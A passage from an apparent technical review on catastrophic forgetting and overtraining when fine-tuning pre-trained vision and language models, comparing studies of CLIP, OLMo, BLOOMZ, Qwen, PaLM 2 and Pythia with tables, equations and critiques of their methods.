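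The damage also depends on architecture. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network pre-trained on the same LAION-2B images, lost 16.9 points, less than half as much as the ViT-B/16. The amount of pre-training predicts the drop fairly well among CLIP models of one architecture, but changing the architecture or training loss can matter as much as going from 400 million images to two billion.

### Familiar photographs and small datasets

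Some of the loss on ImageNet-RIB could come from the choice of fine-tuning data. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and Mai and colleagues found that fine-tuning on some classes lowers the scores of the others. The cartoons and sketches might also bias a model towards an unusual style.

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's own validation set, 50,000 ordinary photographs that cover all 1,000 classes and come from the same source as the photographs in the models' previous round of training. The LAION-2B model's accuracy still fell from 75.6% to 59.4% on ImageNetV2 and from 68.8% to 36.3% on ImageNet-R. The accuracy of the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg fell from 74.0% to 70.6% and from 56.8% to 54.1% on the same two test sets. The head was already trained and the images were similar to the earlier ones, so a random head or a shift between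 old and new data can't explain the collapse. The result fits poorly with the theory of Kumar and colleagues, in which most of the damage comes from the starting head.

The validation set differs from the training set mainly in size, with 50 images per class instead of roughly 1,300. Hwang and colleagues therefore suspected that small datasets were the problem, and fine-tuned the zero-shot LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training set. With few images per class, accuracy fell well below the zero-shot level on the shifted sets and on ImageNet itself, and changing the learning rate or the number of passes did not prevent the drop. As the subsets grew, the accuracy of CLIP models on shifted data collapsed at first and then recovered, while that of the supervised models declined slowly. One possible reading is that early training damages the CLIP features at these settings and only a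 large dataset can rebuild them, though nobody has tested this directly.

Ordinary overfitting seems a less likely explanation. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg learned its fine-tuning data fastest and the OpenAI model slowest, but only the two CLIP models collapsed, both early in training. Stopping at the best validation accuracy didn't help, and the LAION-2B model still lost 40.4 points.

When the fine-tuning task has different classes from ImageNet, the collapse is a case of forgetting. After fine-tuning on StanfordCars, which has 196 kinds of car, the ViT-B/32 CLIP model pre-trained on LAION-2B fell from 66.6% to 6.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The model pre-trained on LAION-100M fell from 52.5% to 43.9%.

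### Remedies

Hwang and colleagues tried most of the standard protections on the same benchmark. The table gives the average change in points for ViT-B/16 models. The last column uses the CLIP model with its zero-shot classifier. Probing and LP-FT do not apply there because they would need a new head.

| Method | ImageNet-1K + AugReg | ImageNet-21K + AugReg | LAION-2B, ImageNet head | LAION-2B, zero-shot head |
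|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | −37.4 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −52.5 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 | −30.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | −13.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | −23.2 |
| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | −18.9 |

LP-FT recovers one of the 38 points. These models already had a good starting head, so there was little for it to fix.

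The result for LoRA depends on the head. With the ImageNet head, the model lost only 3.6 points, but Hwang and colleagues also report that LoRA barely learned the fine-tuning data in those runs, which partly explains the small loss. With the zero-shot head, it lost 52.5 of its 53.5 points, leaving it almost always wrong. The OpenAI and LAION-400M models collapsed similarly, losing 49.2 and 47.8 points. The OpenAI loss is slightly larger than that model's reported starting average of 48.8%, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, but a rounding error couldn't account for so large a drop. Hwang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. They used a single LoRA configuration, with rank 8 on the query and value matrices, so a different learning rate might have prevented it.

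Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is an older method for learning tasks in sequence. It trains every weight but adds a penalty for moving the ones that matter most to what the network already does:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when that weight changes slightly. If one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another, it can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty. On the LAION-2B model, EWC cut the loss from 38.1 points to 12.5, the best result among methods that change the whole network at this learning rate.

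LwF ("learning without forgetting"), which penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, hardly helped. It compares outputs only on the fine-tuning images, so the outputs on all other images can still change. This fits the main idea of feature distortion, even though the head is not the cause here.

WiSE-FT does nothing during training. It averages the weights of the base model and the fully fine-tuned model afterwards:

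W = αW_pre + (1 − α)W_FT.

At the usual setting of α = 0.5, the LAION-2B model still lost 21.6 points. Hwang and colleagues then tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the best one on the test data. For the ImageNet-1K model, the best value was 0.4, which raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.7 points. For the LAION-2B and OpenAI models, it was 0.9, the highest they tried. That mixture is nine-tenths base model, so it is close to not fine-tuning at all, yet accuracy on the shifted sets was still 2.4 and 1.6 points below the base models'. The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the base model with three fine-tuned ones, from full fine-tuning, EWC and LwF. This average did best for nearly all the ImageNet-trained vision transformers, but for the LAION-2B model it was worse than EWC alone.

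### Which layers change

To look for the source of the collapse, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned several ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet-R and used CKA to compare each layer's features before and after fine-tuning. In every model, features changed more in deeper layers. In the LAION-2B and OpenAI models, features in early layers also changed a great deal. The second fully connected layer in the sixth transformer block stood out in these two models because its output features changed much more than its input features.

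Freezing this layer during fine-tuning, to test whether it was responsible for the collapse, increased the loss from 38.1 points to 50.1. The large change in the layer therefore accompanies the collapse, but freezing the layer doesn't prevent it. Other layers may have changed even more to compensate. This result is a reason for caution about studies that measure internal changes without intervening on them.

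### A different optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 is a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers, but methods designed for CLIP models usually use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a rate of around 0.00001. Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AdamW at both rates.

| Pre-training data (ViT-B/16) | Gradient descent, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 | Final accuracy, AdamW at 0.00001 (%) |
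|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K + AugReg | +1.3 | −30.5 | +1.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-21K + AugReg | −5.5 | −49.2 | −2.2 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | −38.0 | −58.6 | −5.7 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −56.1 | −4.8 | 56.7 |

At the gentler setting, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still fitted 99.7% of its fine-tuning data. Hwang and colleagues stress that the two CLIP models still lost more than the supervised ones. But the reversal in final accuracy disappeared, and the LAION-2B model finished about a point above the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg and 12 points above the ImageNet-1K model. A developer who tunes the optimiser would therefore have no reason to choose the base model with less pre-training.

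With AdamW at 0.001 (the middle column), the supervised models collapsed too, although they fitted their fine-tuning data almost perfectly. The CLIP models reached only 49.9% and 78.7% on the fine-tuning data. All four models can therefore collapse, but the ones with more pre-training do so at settings that the others tolerate. Lowering the learning rate alone did not protect them. When Hwang and colleagues kept gradient descent and reduced the rate by factors of 2 to 20, the damage came later, but the LAION-2B model had still lost much more than 5.5 points by the time it had fitted the data.

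The gentler setting also nearly removes the trend within the CLIP family. With zero-shot heads, the ViT-B/16 models pre-trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B lost 2.2 and 2.6 points. The OpenAI model, also pre-trained on 400 million images, lost 0.9, so the two models with equal amounts of data differ by more than the two LAION models do. Hwang and colleagues did not repeat the ViT-B/32 comparison, which has the cleanest trend, at this setting.

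### Successive checkpoints of a language model

Some developers of language models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pre-training. These allow a cleaner comparison than image models from different sources, which differ in more than their amount of pre-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. They fully fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using 180,000 examples from Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the rate that scored best on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers against those of a reference model.

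Before fine-tuning, every extra stretch of pre-training improved the model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it was about as good as the fine-tuned checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, which they define as happening when pre-training beyond some number of tokens makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning or another modification.

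"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of 2% or 3%, and the evidence for the drop comes mainly from the last two checkpoints of a single pre-training run. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on the new task kept rising with more pre-training, so the models had not lost their general ability to learn. The later checkpoints ended up worse than the earlier ones only on some older abilities, such as everyday physical reasoning.

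The problem begins to appear in OLMo-1B at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. A common rule for using a fixed computing budget efficiently is about 20 tokens per weight, but developers of small models often use far more. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per weight. It remains unclear whether the effect depends on this ratio, the total number of tokens, or something else about the larger model.

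### Controlled runs and added noise

The OLMo checkpoints don't isolate the effect of more pre-training data, because developers also lower the learning rate as pre-training proceeds. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, regardless of its length.

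They measured lost abilities by perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a lower value means better predictions. Before any fine-tuning, they tried something simpler and added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with covariance γ²Σ.

Σ is the covariance of the model's initial random weights, so each layer received noise in proportion to its original scale. The factor γ sets the overall amount of noise, and Springer and colleagues varied it from 0.0025 to 0.04. For a given amount of noise, perplexity rose more the longer the model had been pre-trained, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

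Progressive sensitivity alone doesn't make longer pre-training harmful, because the base model also improves. At first this improvement outweighs the added sensitivity, so the noisy model's perplexity falls. Later the base model improves little while sensitivity keeps growing, so the noisy model's perplexity rises again. With more noise, the rise began after fewer tokens.

Models with more pre-training also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pre-training, so the same amount of movement did more harm to models with more pre-training.

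Developers normally tune the learning rate, however, and a more sensitive model might just need a smaller one. Springer and colleagues therefore tuned the rate for performance on each new task. On maths, Python code and two classification tasks, web-text perplexity still eventually got worse with more pre-training. On two of the six tasks they show, RTE and a question-sorting task called TREC, performance on the new task also got worse. A rate below the best one delayed the damage to web-text perplexity but somewhat reduced performance on the new task. Whether overtraining appears depends on how fast the best learning rate falls as pre-training continues. If it falls quickly enough, both kinds of performance can keep improving.

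Changing the fine-tuning data also helps. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* suggested mixing old data back in as a remedy, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on the OLMo-1B checkpoints. One version mixed a fixed fraction of pre-training text into the instruction data, and another moved gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction loss. Both kept strong performance on the new task and reduced the damage from overtraining. The problem therefore comes partly from the abrupt switch of data, not only from the checkpoint.

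### Why sensitivity might grow

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, W₁W₂, that learns to reproduce a d by d matrix. A singular value decomposition splits that matrix into d features with strengths s₁ > s₂ > … > s_d. If its weights start small, the network learns the features roughly one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them with longer pre-training.

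Suppose that it has learned the first n features exactly. Each missing feature adds the square of its strength to the error. Noise with variance γ² in every weight adds error in proportion to the strengths the network has learned, because one layer multiplies the noise in the other. In this idealised case, leaving out a constant, the expected error is

Σᵢ>ₙ sᵢ² + 2dγ² Σᵢ≤ₙ sᵢ.

Learning feature n removes sₙ² from the first sum and adds 2dγ²sₙ to the second, so it helps only if sₙ is greater than 2dγ². For example, with four features of strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and noise with γ² = 0.1, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.8.

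| Features learned | Error before noise | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 0 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 3.2 | 8.45 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.8 | 6.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 5.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

Learning the fourth feature makes the base model perfect but the noisy model slightly worse. The model learns weak features last, so the harm appears late in pre-training, as in the experiments.

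The fine-tuning task has the same features as the old task, but with strengths tₙ instead of sₙ. Fine-tuning moves the features that the network learned in pre-training to their new strengths and leaves the others at zero. Feature n then adds an error of (tₙ − sₙ)² on the old task if the network learned it in pre-training, and sₙ² if it did not. Learning the feature in pre-training therefore makes the fine-tuned model worse at the old task whenever tₙ is more than twice sₙ. The formal theorem is that, without regularisation, overtraining is inevitable if the new task amplifies all the later features enough. Penalising movement away from the pre-trained weights delays overtraining but makes the model worse at the new task.

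This theory explains why OLMo-1B lost abilities, but not why its AlpacaEval scores fell. In the theoretical model, a network with less pre-training keeps more of its old performance because it can't use features it hasn't learned, and it does worse on the new task for the same reason. The mechanism also differs from feature distortion as Kumar and colleagues describe it, because the training inputs here cover every direction and the theoretical model has no separate head.

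Sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves around the current weights, offers a more general explanation. If the loss is close to a quadratic function there, adding random noise to the weights raises it in proportion to the sum of its curvatures. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes overtraining to learning rate decay during pre-training, which increases sharpness. Springer and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation worked for tiny changes to the weights. For changes as large as those in fine-tuning, the actual loss was well above what the approximation predicted, so curvature at the starting point is not the full explanation.

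### Stronger pre-training can also slow LoRA

Parameter-efficient methods may not avoid the problem. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, analyse a case in which pre-training has already found the right direction and still delays learning. Their setting is a single-index model, in which the correct answer depends on the input only through one weighted sum, y = φ(w\*ᵀx), for some function φ and a vector w\* of length 1. The adapted network is

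φ((μw\* + ua)ᵀx).

The frozen pre-trained weights are μw\*, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of pre-training. LoRA trains a number u and a unit vector a, which correspond to its two thin matrices. As in practice, u starts near zero and a starts in a random direction. The overlap m between a and w\* therefore also starts small, around 1/√d for d-dimensional inputs.

In the simplest case φ leaves its input unchanged, and with small steps the early training follows

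du/dt = −u + (1 − μ)m,
dm/dt = (1 − μ)u.

Each of the two small quantities grows only with the help of the other, and the factor 1 − μ controls how much help it gets. Better pre-training leaves less error to correct, so this factor and the gradient signal shrink. The time before u or m becomes large is approximately (τ/2) ln d, with

τ = (1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)) / (2(1 − μ)²).

For μ = 0.5, τ is about 4.8, and for μ = 0.9 it is about 101, so the better pre-trained network takes 21 times as long to start making real progress. Its initial mean squared error is much smaller, 0.01 compared with 0.25, but the other network's error later becomes the lower of the two.

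Both networks eventually reach the right answer, so the harm here is delay. The delay comes from LoRA's product form. Full fine-tuning of the same linear model would move the weights straight towards w\*, and the remaining error would shrink at the same relative rate for any value of μ.

Results vary across other functions. With two common smooth functions, the delay also grows steadily with μ. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, pre-training speeds up learning slightly until μ reaches about 0.2, and stronger pre-training slows it down. With certain polynomials, the network gets stuck near its starting point at an intermediate strength of pre-training. Training first on the squares of the correct answers, and then on the answers themselves, prevents this and in several cases makes stronger pre-training an advantage.

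Nwemadji and colleagues also tried LoRA on two small vision transformers, starting from successive pre-training checkpoints. They pre-trained one on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training a new head alongside LoRA. They pre-trained the other on handwritten letters and adapted it to pictures of clothing.

| Pre-training → new task | Checkpoint | Accuracy on pre-training task (%) | Accuracy on new task (%) |
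|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 50 | 73.1 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 100 | 75.3 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 200 | 76.0 | 35.6 |
| Letters → clothing | 2 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Letters → clothing | 5 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Letters → clothing | 100 | 93.3 | 77.5 |

In both cases, the latest checkpoint performed best on its original task and adapted worst. On the second pair, some extra pre-training improved adaptation before further pre-training began to hurt it.

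It is less clear that the theory's mechanism is responsible. The theory concerns pre-training that points in the right direction for the new task, and the house numbers in SVHN have little to do with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Later checkpoints may have more specialised features that are less useful elsewhere. If a slow start were the only problem, the gap should also close eventually, but on SVHN it widened from 3.4 points after 20 passes over the data to 4.7 after 100. Accuracy was still rising, though, so longer training might have changed that.

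### Stability after longer pre-training

*The Butterfly Effect* provides related evidence from stability tests, which copy a network during fine-tuning, change the copy's weights slightly, and train both networks on the same data in the same order. The tests then measure the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along the line, the networks have reached separate solutions. The height of the rise, called the barrier, measures how far training has diverged.

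On two of the five language tasks tested, RTE and the question-answering task QNLI, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on maths problems could also become less stable with longer pre-training. In both models, disturbances had a greater effect when they were larger or came earlier in fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the late BERT checkpoint had overfitted its pre-training data, which it had been trained on about 100 times, and links this to catastrophic overtraining. That explanation would apply less well to a model trained on most of its data only once.

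In small vision models, by contrast, more pre-training made fine-tuning more stable. A ResNet-50 fully pre-trained on CIFAR-100 was much more stable when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 than one taken from the first 0.24% of pre-training, and the same held with the datasets swapped. A checkpoint from so early in training is close to a random network, and almost any pre-training should make it more stable. The result therefore doesn't contradict the language comparisons with BERT and OLMo, which concern much later stages of pre-training.

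## Experiments that vary model size

Experiments that vary model size have produced conflicting results, though size looks easier to study than the amount of pre-training. Developers often release a language model in several sizes with similar pre-training, so researchers can fine-tune every size on the same examples and compare what each forgets. Forgetting grew with size in the BLOOMZ models, shrank with size in PaLM 2 and Pythia, and followed much the same trade-off at three sizes of Qwen. The studies differ in how they measure forgetting, what learning rate they use and how long they train, and these choices seem to matter at least as much as model size.

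### Larger models with more to lose

The main evidence that larger models forget more comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (a different group from the Luo, Lee and colleagues who studied artificial grammars). They used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models that can already follow instructions, in sizes from 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights. They trained each model on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with the same data and learning rate at every size. After each task they tested older abilities and calculated the relative loss

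(R₀ − Rₘ)/R₀,

where R₀ is the score before any training and Rₘ the score after task m. Their measure of forgetting is the average over all five stages.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, forgetting rose with each increase in model size, from 9.5% to 10.7%, 14.6% and 18.4%. On a set of reasoning tests, it was 6.7% for the smallest model and 13.6% for the largest. On reading comprehension, it peaked at 27.6% in the 3-billion-weight model and was 26.8% in the largest.

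Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models forget more because they start with higher scores and end with about the same ones. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. After training, all four models scored between 23.8% and 25.6%, so they had lost almost all their ability on this test. When every model falls to chance, the one that started highest must show the largest loss, whether or not it forgets more easily.

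Reading comprehension is more informative because the models stayed above the guessing level, which is also 25%. The table compares scores before the first task and after the last.

| BLOOMZ size | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 12.6 | 29% | 71% |
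| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

The largest model lost more than the smallest, both in points and as a share of its starting score. But part of every score comes from guessing. If we subtract 25 points from each score to account for this, the smallest model lost 81% of its starting score and the largest lost 66%. Which model lost the larger share therefore depends on whether we count the points from guessing. For a developer choosing between the models, the final score is what matters, and the largest BLOOMZ finished ahead of the smallest on all three kinds of test.

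In the same study, Luo and colleagues found one exception when they trained two sizes of mT0, a model with a different architecture and similar instruction data. On the reasoning tests, the 3.7-billion-weight version fell from 48.6% to 38.4% and the 1.2-billion-weight version from 45.4% to 40.2%, so the larger model started three points ahead and finished two behind. The reversal is small and comes from a single order of tasks. Guessing would score roughly 37% on these tests, so both models had lost most of their ability.

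### The baseline effect

A model with a higher starting score can forget more than another model of the same size. On reading comprehension, BLOOM-7.1B fell 6.7 points, from 38.3% to 31.6%, while its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ-7.1B, fell 15.7 points, from 48.8% to 33.1%. The trend across the BLOOMZ sizes could therefore come from their starting scores alone.

A model that starts with a higher score doesn't always forget more. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, started three points ahead of LLaMA on reading comprehension but forgot only 10.3%, compared with LLaMA's 31.7%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's varied instruction data. BLOOMZ was also instruction-tuned but didn't have the same protection, so the protection evidently depends on the data or the model.

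The starting score affects gains as well as losses. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can read a program and work out which of its functions call which others when it runs. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 8,454 programs. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted calls that are correct with the share of real calls the model finds.

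| Qwen2.5-Coder size | Before | After | Gain | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.5 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 61% |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 | 41.3 | 57% |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 | 24.6 | 46% |

The starting scores span 37 points but the final scores only 6. This is what I​ will call the baseline effect: training brings different models to similar levels, so the change depends heavily on where each began. A straight line describes it:

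final score = a + b × starting score,
change = a − (1 − b) × starting score.

If b is less than 1, the change falls as the starting score rises, and eventually becomes negative. The line through the smallest and largest coding models has a = 63.5 and b = 0.16. It predicts 68.0 for the middle model, close to the actual 68.4. The corresponding line for reading comprehension in BLOOMZ has b = 0.48. Shrinking gains in one study and growing losses in the other can thus both fit a line with b less than 1.

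For example, the line for the coding models crosses zero change at a starting score of about 76. If that line held, a base model that started above 76 would get worse with the same training. Nobody has shown this. All three models improved, three points can't establish a straight line, and Li and colleagues used LoRA at rank 256, not full fine-tuning. The training data could cause such a decline. GPT-5.4, which scored 60.0 on the test, wrote the explanations that the coding models learned to imitate. A model that already had a better method might learn a worse one from those explanations.

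Li and colleagues explain the shrinking gains differently. They think small models mostly make bookkeeping errors, such as naming functions in the wrong format, which are easy to train away, while fixing the larger models' remaining errors requires better reasoning. Neither explanation requires larger models to have more fragile features.

### Comparing models at equal performance on the new task

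Using one learning rate for every size creates another problem, because the same rate may change one model slightly and another a lot. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) largely avoids this by training many versions of each model. The paper mainly compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but it also compares supervised fine-tuning across three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion weights) on a set of chemistry questions.

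In the main experiments, with the 3-billion-weight model, they tried five learning rates, four batch sizes, two learning rate schedules and one or two passes over the data. They plotted each run's accuracy on the new task against its average score on older tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following, then drew a curve through the runs with the best combinations of the two. The curve shows the least forgetting they could achieve at each level of new-task accuracy, so it doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky setting.

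When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated this at all three sizes, the larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, reaching high accuracy on chemistry meant losing a substantial part of the older abilities. This is better evidence than a comparison at a single learning rate, although it covers one task and they present it only as a plot. Even the model with 14 billion weights forgot, though the three models may not have lost exactly the same amount.

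They present the result as a challenge to earlier work in which forgetting diminished with model size. They cite the BLOOMZ study as an example, but that study found that forgetting increased with size.

Their wider theory suggests why size might matter little. Across their language model runs, 71% of the variation in forgetting was accounted for by how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On this account, a larger model would forget less only if it could learn the new task with a smaller change to its outputs.

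### A small model that stopped writing other languages

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization* has the clearest case of a larger model doing better. Whitehouse, Huot and colleagues (2023) trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, XXS and S, to summarise news articles in English, then tested them on articles in dozens of other languages. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary.

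| Model | Method | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XXS | Full fine-tuning | 32.6 | 5.2 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | LoRA | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| PaLM 2 S | Full fine-tuning | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| PaLM 2 S | LoRA | 39.6 | 33.3 |

In the small model, full fine-tuning scored slightly above LoRA on English but 16 points below it on other languages. In the larger model, the two methods were level. The fully fine-tuned small model mostly answered in English, whatever the article's language. For example, when given a Hausa article about Nigeria closing its borders, it wrote in English about the president appointing his deputy to a council.

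Some of the lost ability was easy to recover. In a related experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues fully fine-tuned the small model on ten languages and tested it on ten others, where it scored 14.5. Further training with only 16 examples per new language raised this to 22.3. A model can hardly learn Somali or Thai from 16 news articles, so the first round of training must have left much of the ability intact. The LoRA version still did better with the same examples, scoring 24.7.

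Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the larger model does not suffer catastrophic forgetting, but their table has no scores from before training, so it supports only the narrower claim that full fine-tuning did no more harm than LoRA. They also selected checkpoints by performance on English, which can't guard against the loss of other languages. With only two models, it is hard to know whether size or some other difference protected the larger one. Still, the result goes against the baseline effect, because the larger model had more to lose, judging by its LoRA scores, and full fine-tuning still did it no more harm than LoRA.

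### Tokens per weight in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models designed for comparisons across size. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) trained five Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. The paper reports the average increase in loss per token, in nats. An increase of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before, and 3.1 nats means 22 times less.

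| Pythia size | Korean tokens per weight | Forgetting (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.247 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.10 |

The figure for the smallest model comes from a reduced learning rate. The model lost 3.1 nats at the rate at which it learned the most Korean, so the full range is 3.1 to 0.1 nats.

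The larger models forgot less, but every model saw the same amount of Korean, so the smallest had about 73 times as many tokens per weight as the largest. Han and colleagues argue that the large models forgot little because they had too little training, not because they were large. They acknowledge that the table alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

To test theirs, they trained the two largest models for longer. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, forgetting rose slowly, from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-weight model and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12-billion-weight one. The largest model would need about 2.9 billion tokens of Korean to match the smallest model's tokens per weight. If every fourfold increase in training kept multiplying its forgetting by the same factor, forgetting would then reach roughly 0.24 nats, about half of the smallest model's 0.49 at the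 same learning rate. This extrapolates a long way from two measurements, but it suggests that tokens per weight explain only part of the difference.

It also isn't obvious why this ratio should matter. At a given batch size, training on 40 million tokens updates each weight the same number of times in a small model as in a large one. The ratio doesn't explain the BLOOMZ results, where the larger models also had fewer training tokens per weight but forgot more. It also predicts little across model families. OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B had almost the same ratio, but OLMo lost 1.14 nats and Pythia lost 0.47, though OLMo was trained at three times the learning rate.

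The learning rate is a confound within the Pythia family too. Han and colleagues chose the rate at which each model learned the most Korean, which was 0.0003 for the smallest Pythia and 0.00003 for the largest. The 3.1 and 0.1 nats therefore come from models whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten. The results at equal rates are as follows.

| Learning rate | Forgetting at 160 million weights (nats) | Forgetting at 12 billion weights (nats) |
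|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.0003 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

At the lowest of these learning rates, the large model forgot roughly one-fourteenth as much as the small one. At ten times that rate, it forgot almost twice as much as the small one, so a study that used only one learning rate could have attributed either result to model size.

The effect of model size on forgetting also depends on the training text. When Han and colleagues trained on mathematics instead of Korean, the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia forgot slightly more than the 410-million-weight one at the same learning rate, 0.056 nats compared with 0.043. On code, the two forgot almost the same amount, 0.083 and 0.080 nats respectively. The larger model forgot clearly less only on Korean.

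### The same cause at every size

Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting to the head, which in a language model holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. For a token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to its row is

(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh if it is not,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t and h is the list of features. Many English tokens are rarely or never the correct answer in Korean text. Training therefore keeps pushing their rows in the direction that makes them less likely, with almost nothing pushing back.

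These gradients are tiny because pₜ is tiny, so plain gradient descent would barely change the weights. Adam still takes nearly full-sized steps, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, plus a small constant ε. The rows for unused tokens therefore drift steadily, and the model gets worse at predicting English.

Raising ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 in the head alone stops most of this drift. At the settings in the first Pythia table, this change removed 73%, 44%, 45%, 60% and 65% of the forgetting in the five Pythia models, from smallest to largest. Averaged over three runs, the models learned no less Korean than before. However, in two of six runs, the 410-million-weight model forgot almost as much as before and learned less Korean.

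The percentages don't consistently rise or fall with model size. The large and small models seem to forget for much the same reason. That reason isn't feature distortion, because the weights responsible come after the features. But the remedy has limits. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the smallest model forgot more with the higher ε than without it. And when the new data resembled the old, as with English instructions, most of the forgetting came from layers below the head.

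### Width and movement of the features

Experiments on networks without pre-training suggest another reason why the effect of size varies. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why earlier studies of image networks disagree. It reports that Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger networks forget less if they are pre-trained, but not if they start from random weights. It also cites a second group, which found that wider networks forget less even when they start from random weights, and a third, which found that this benefit disappears with longer training.

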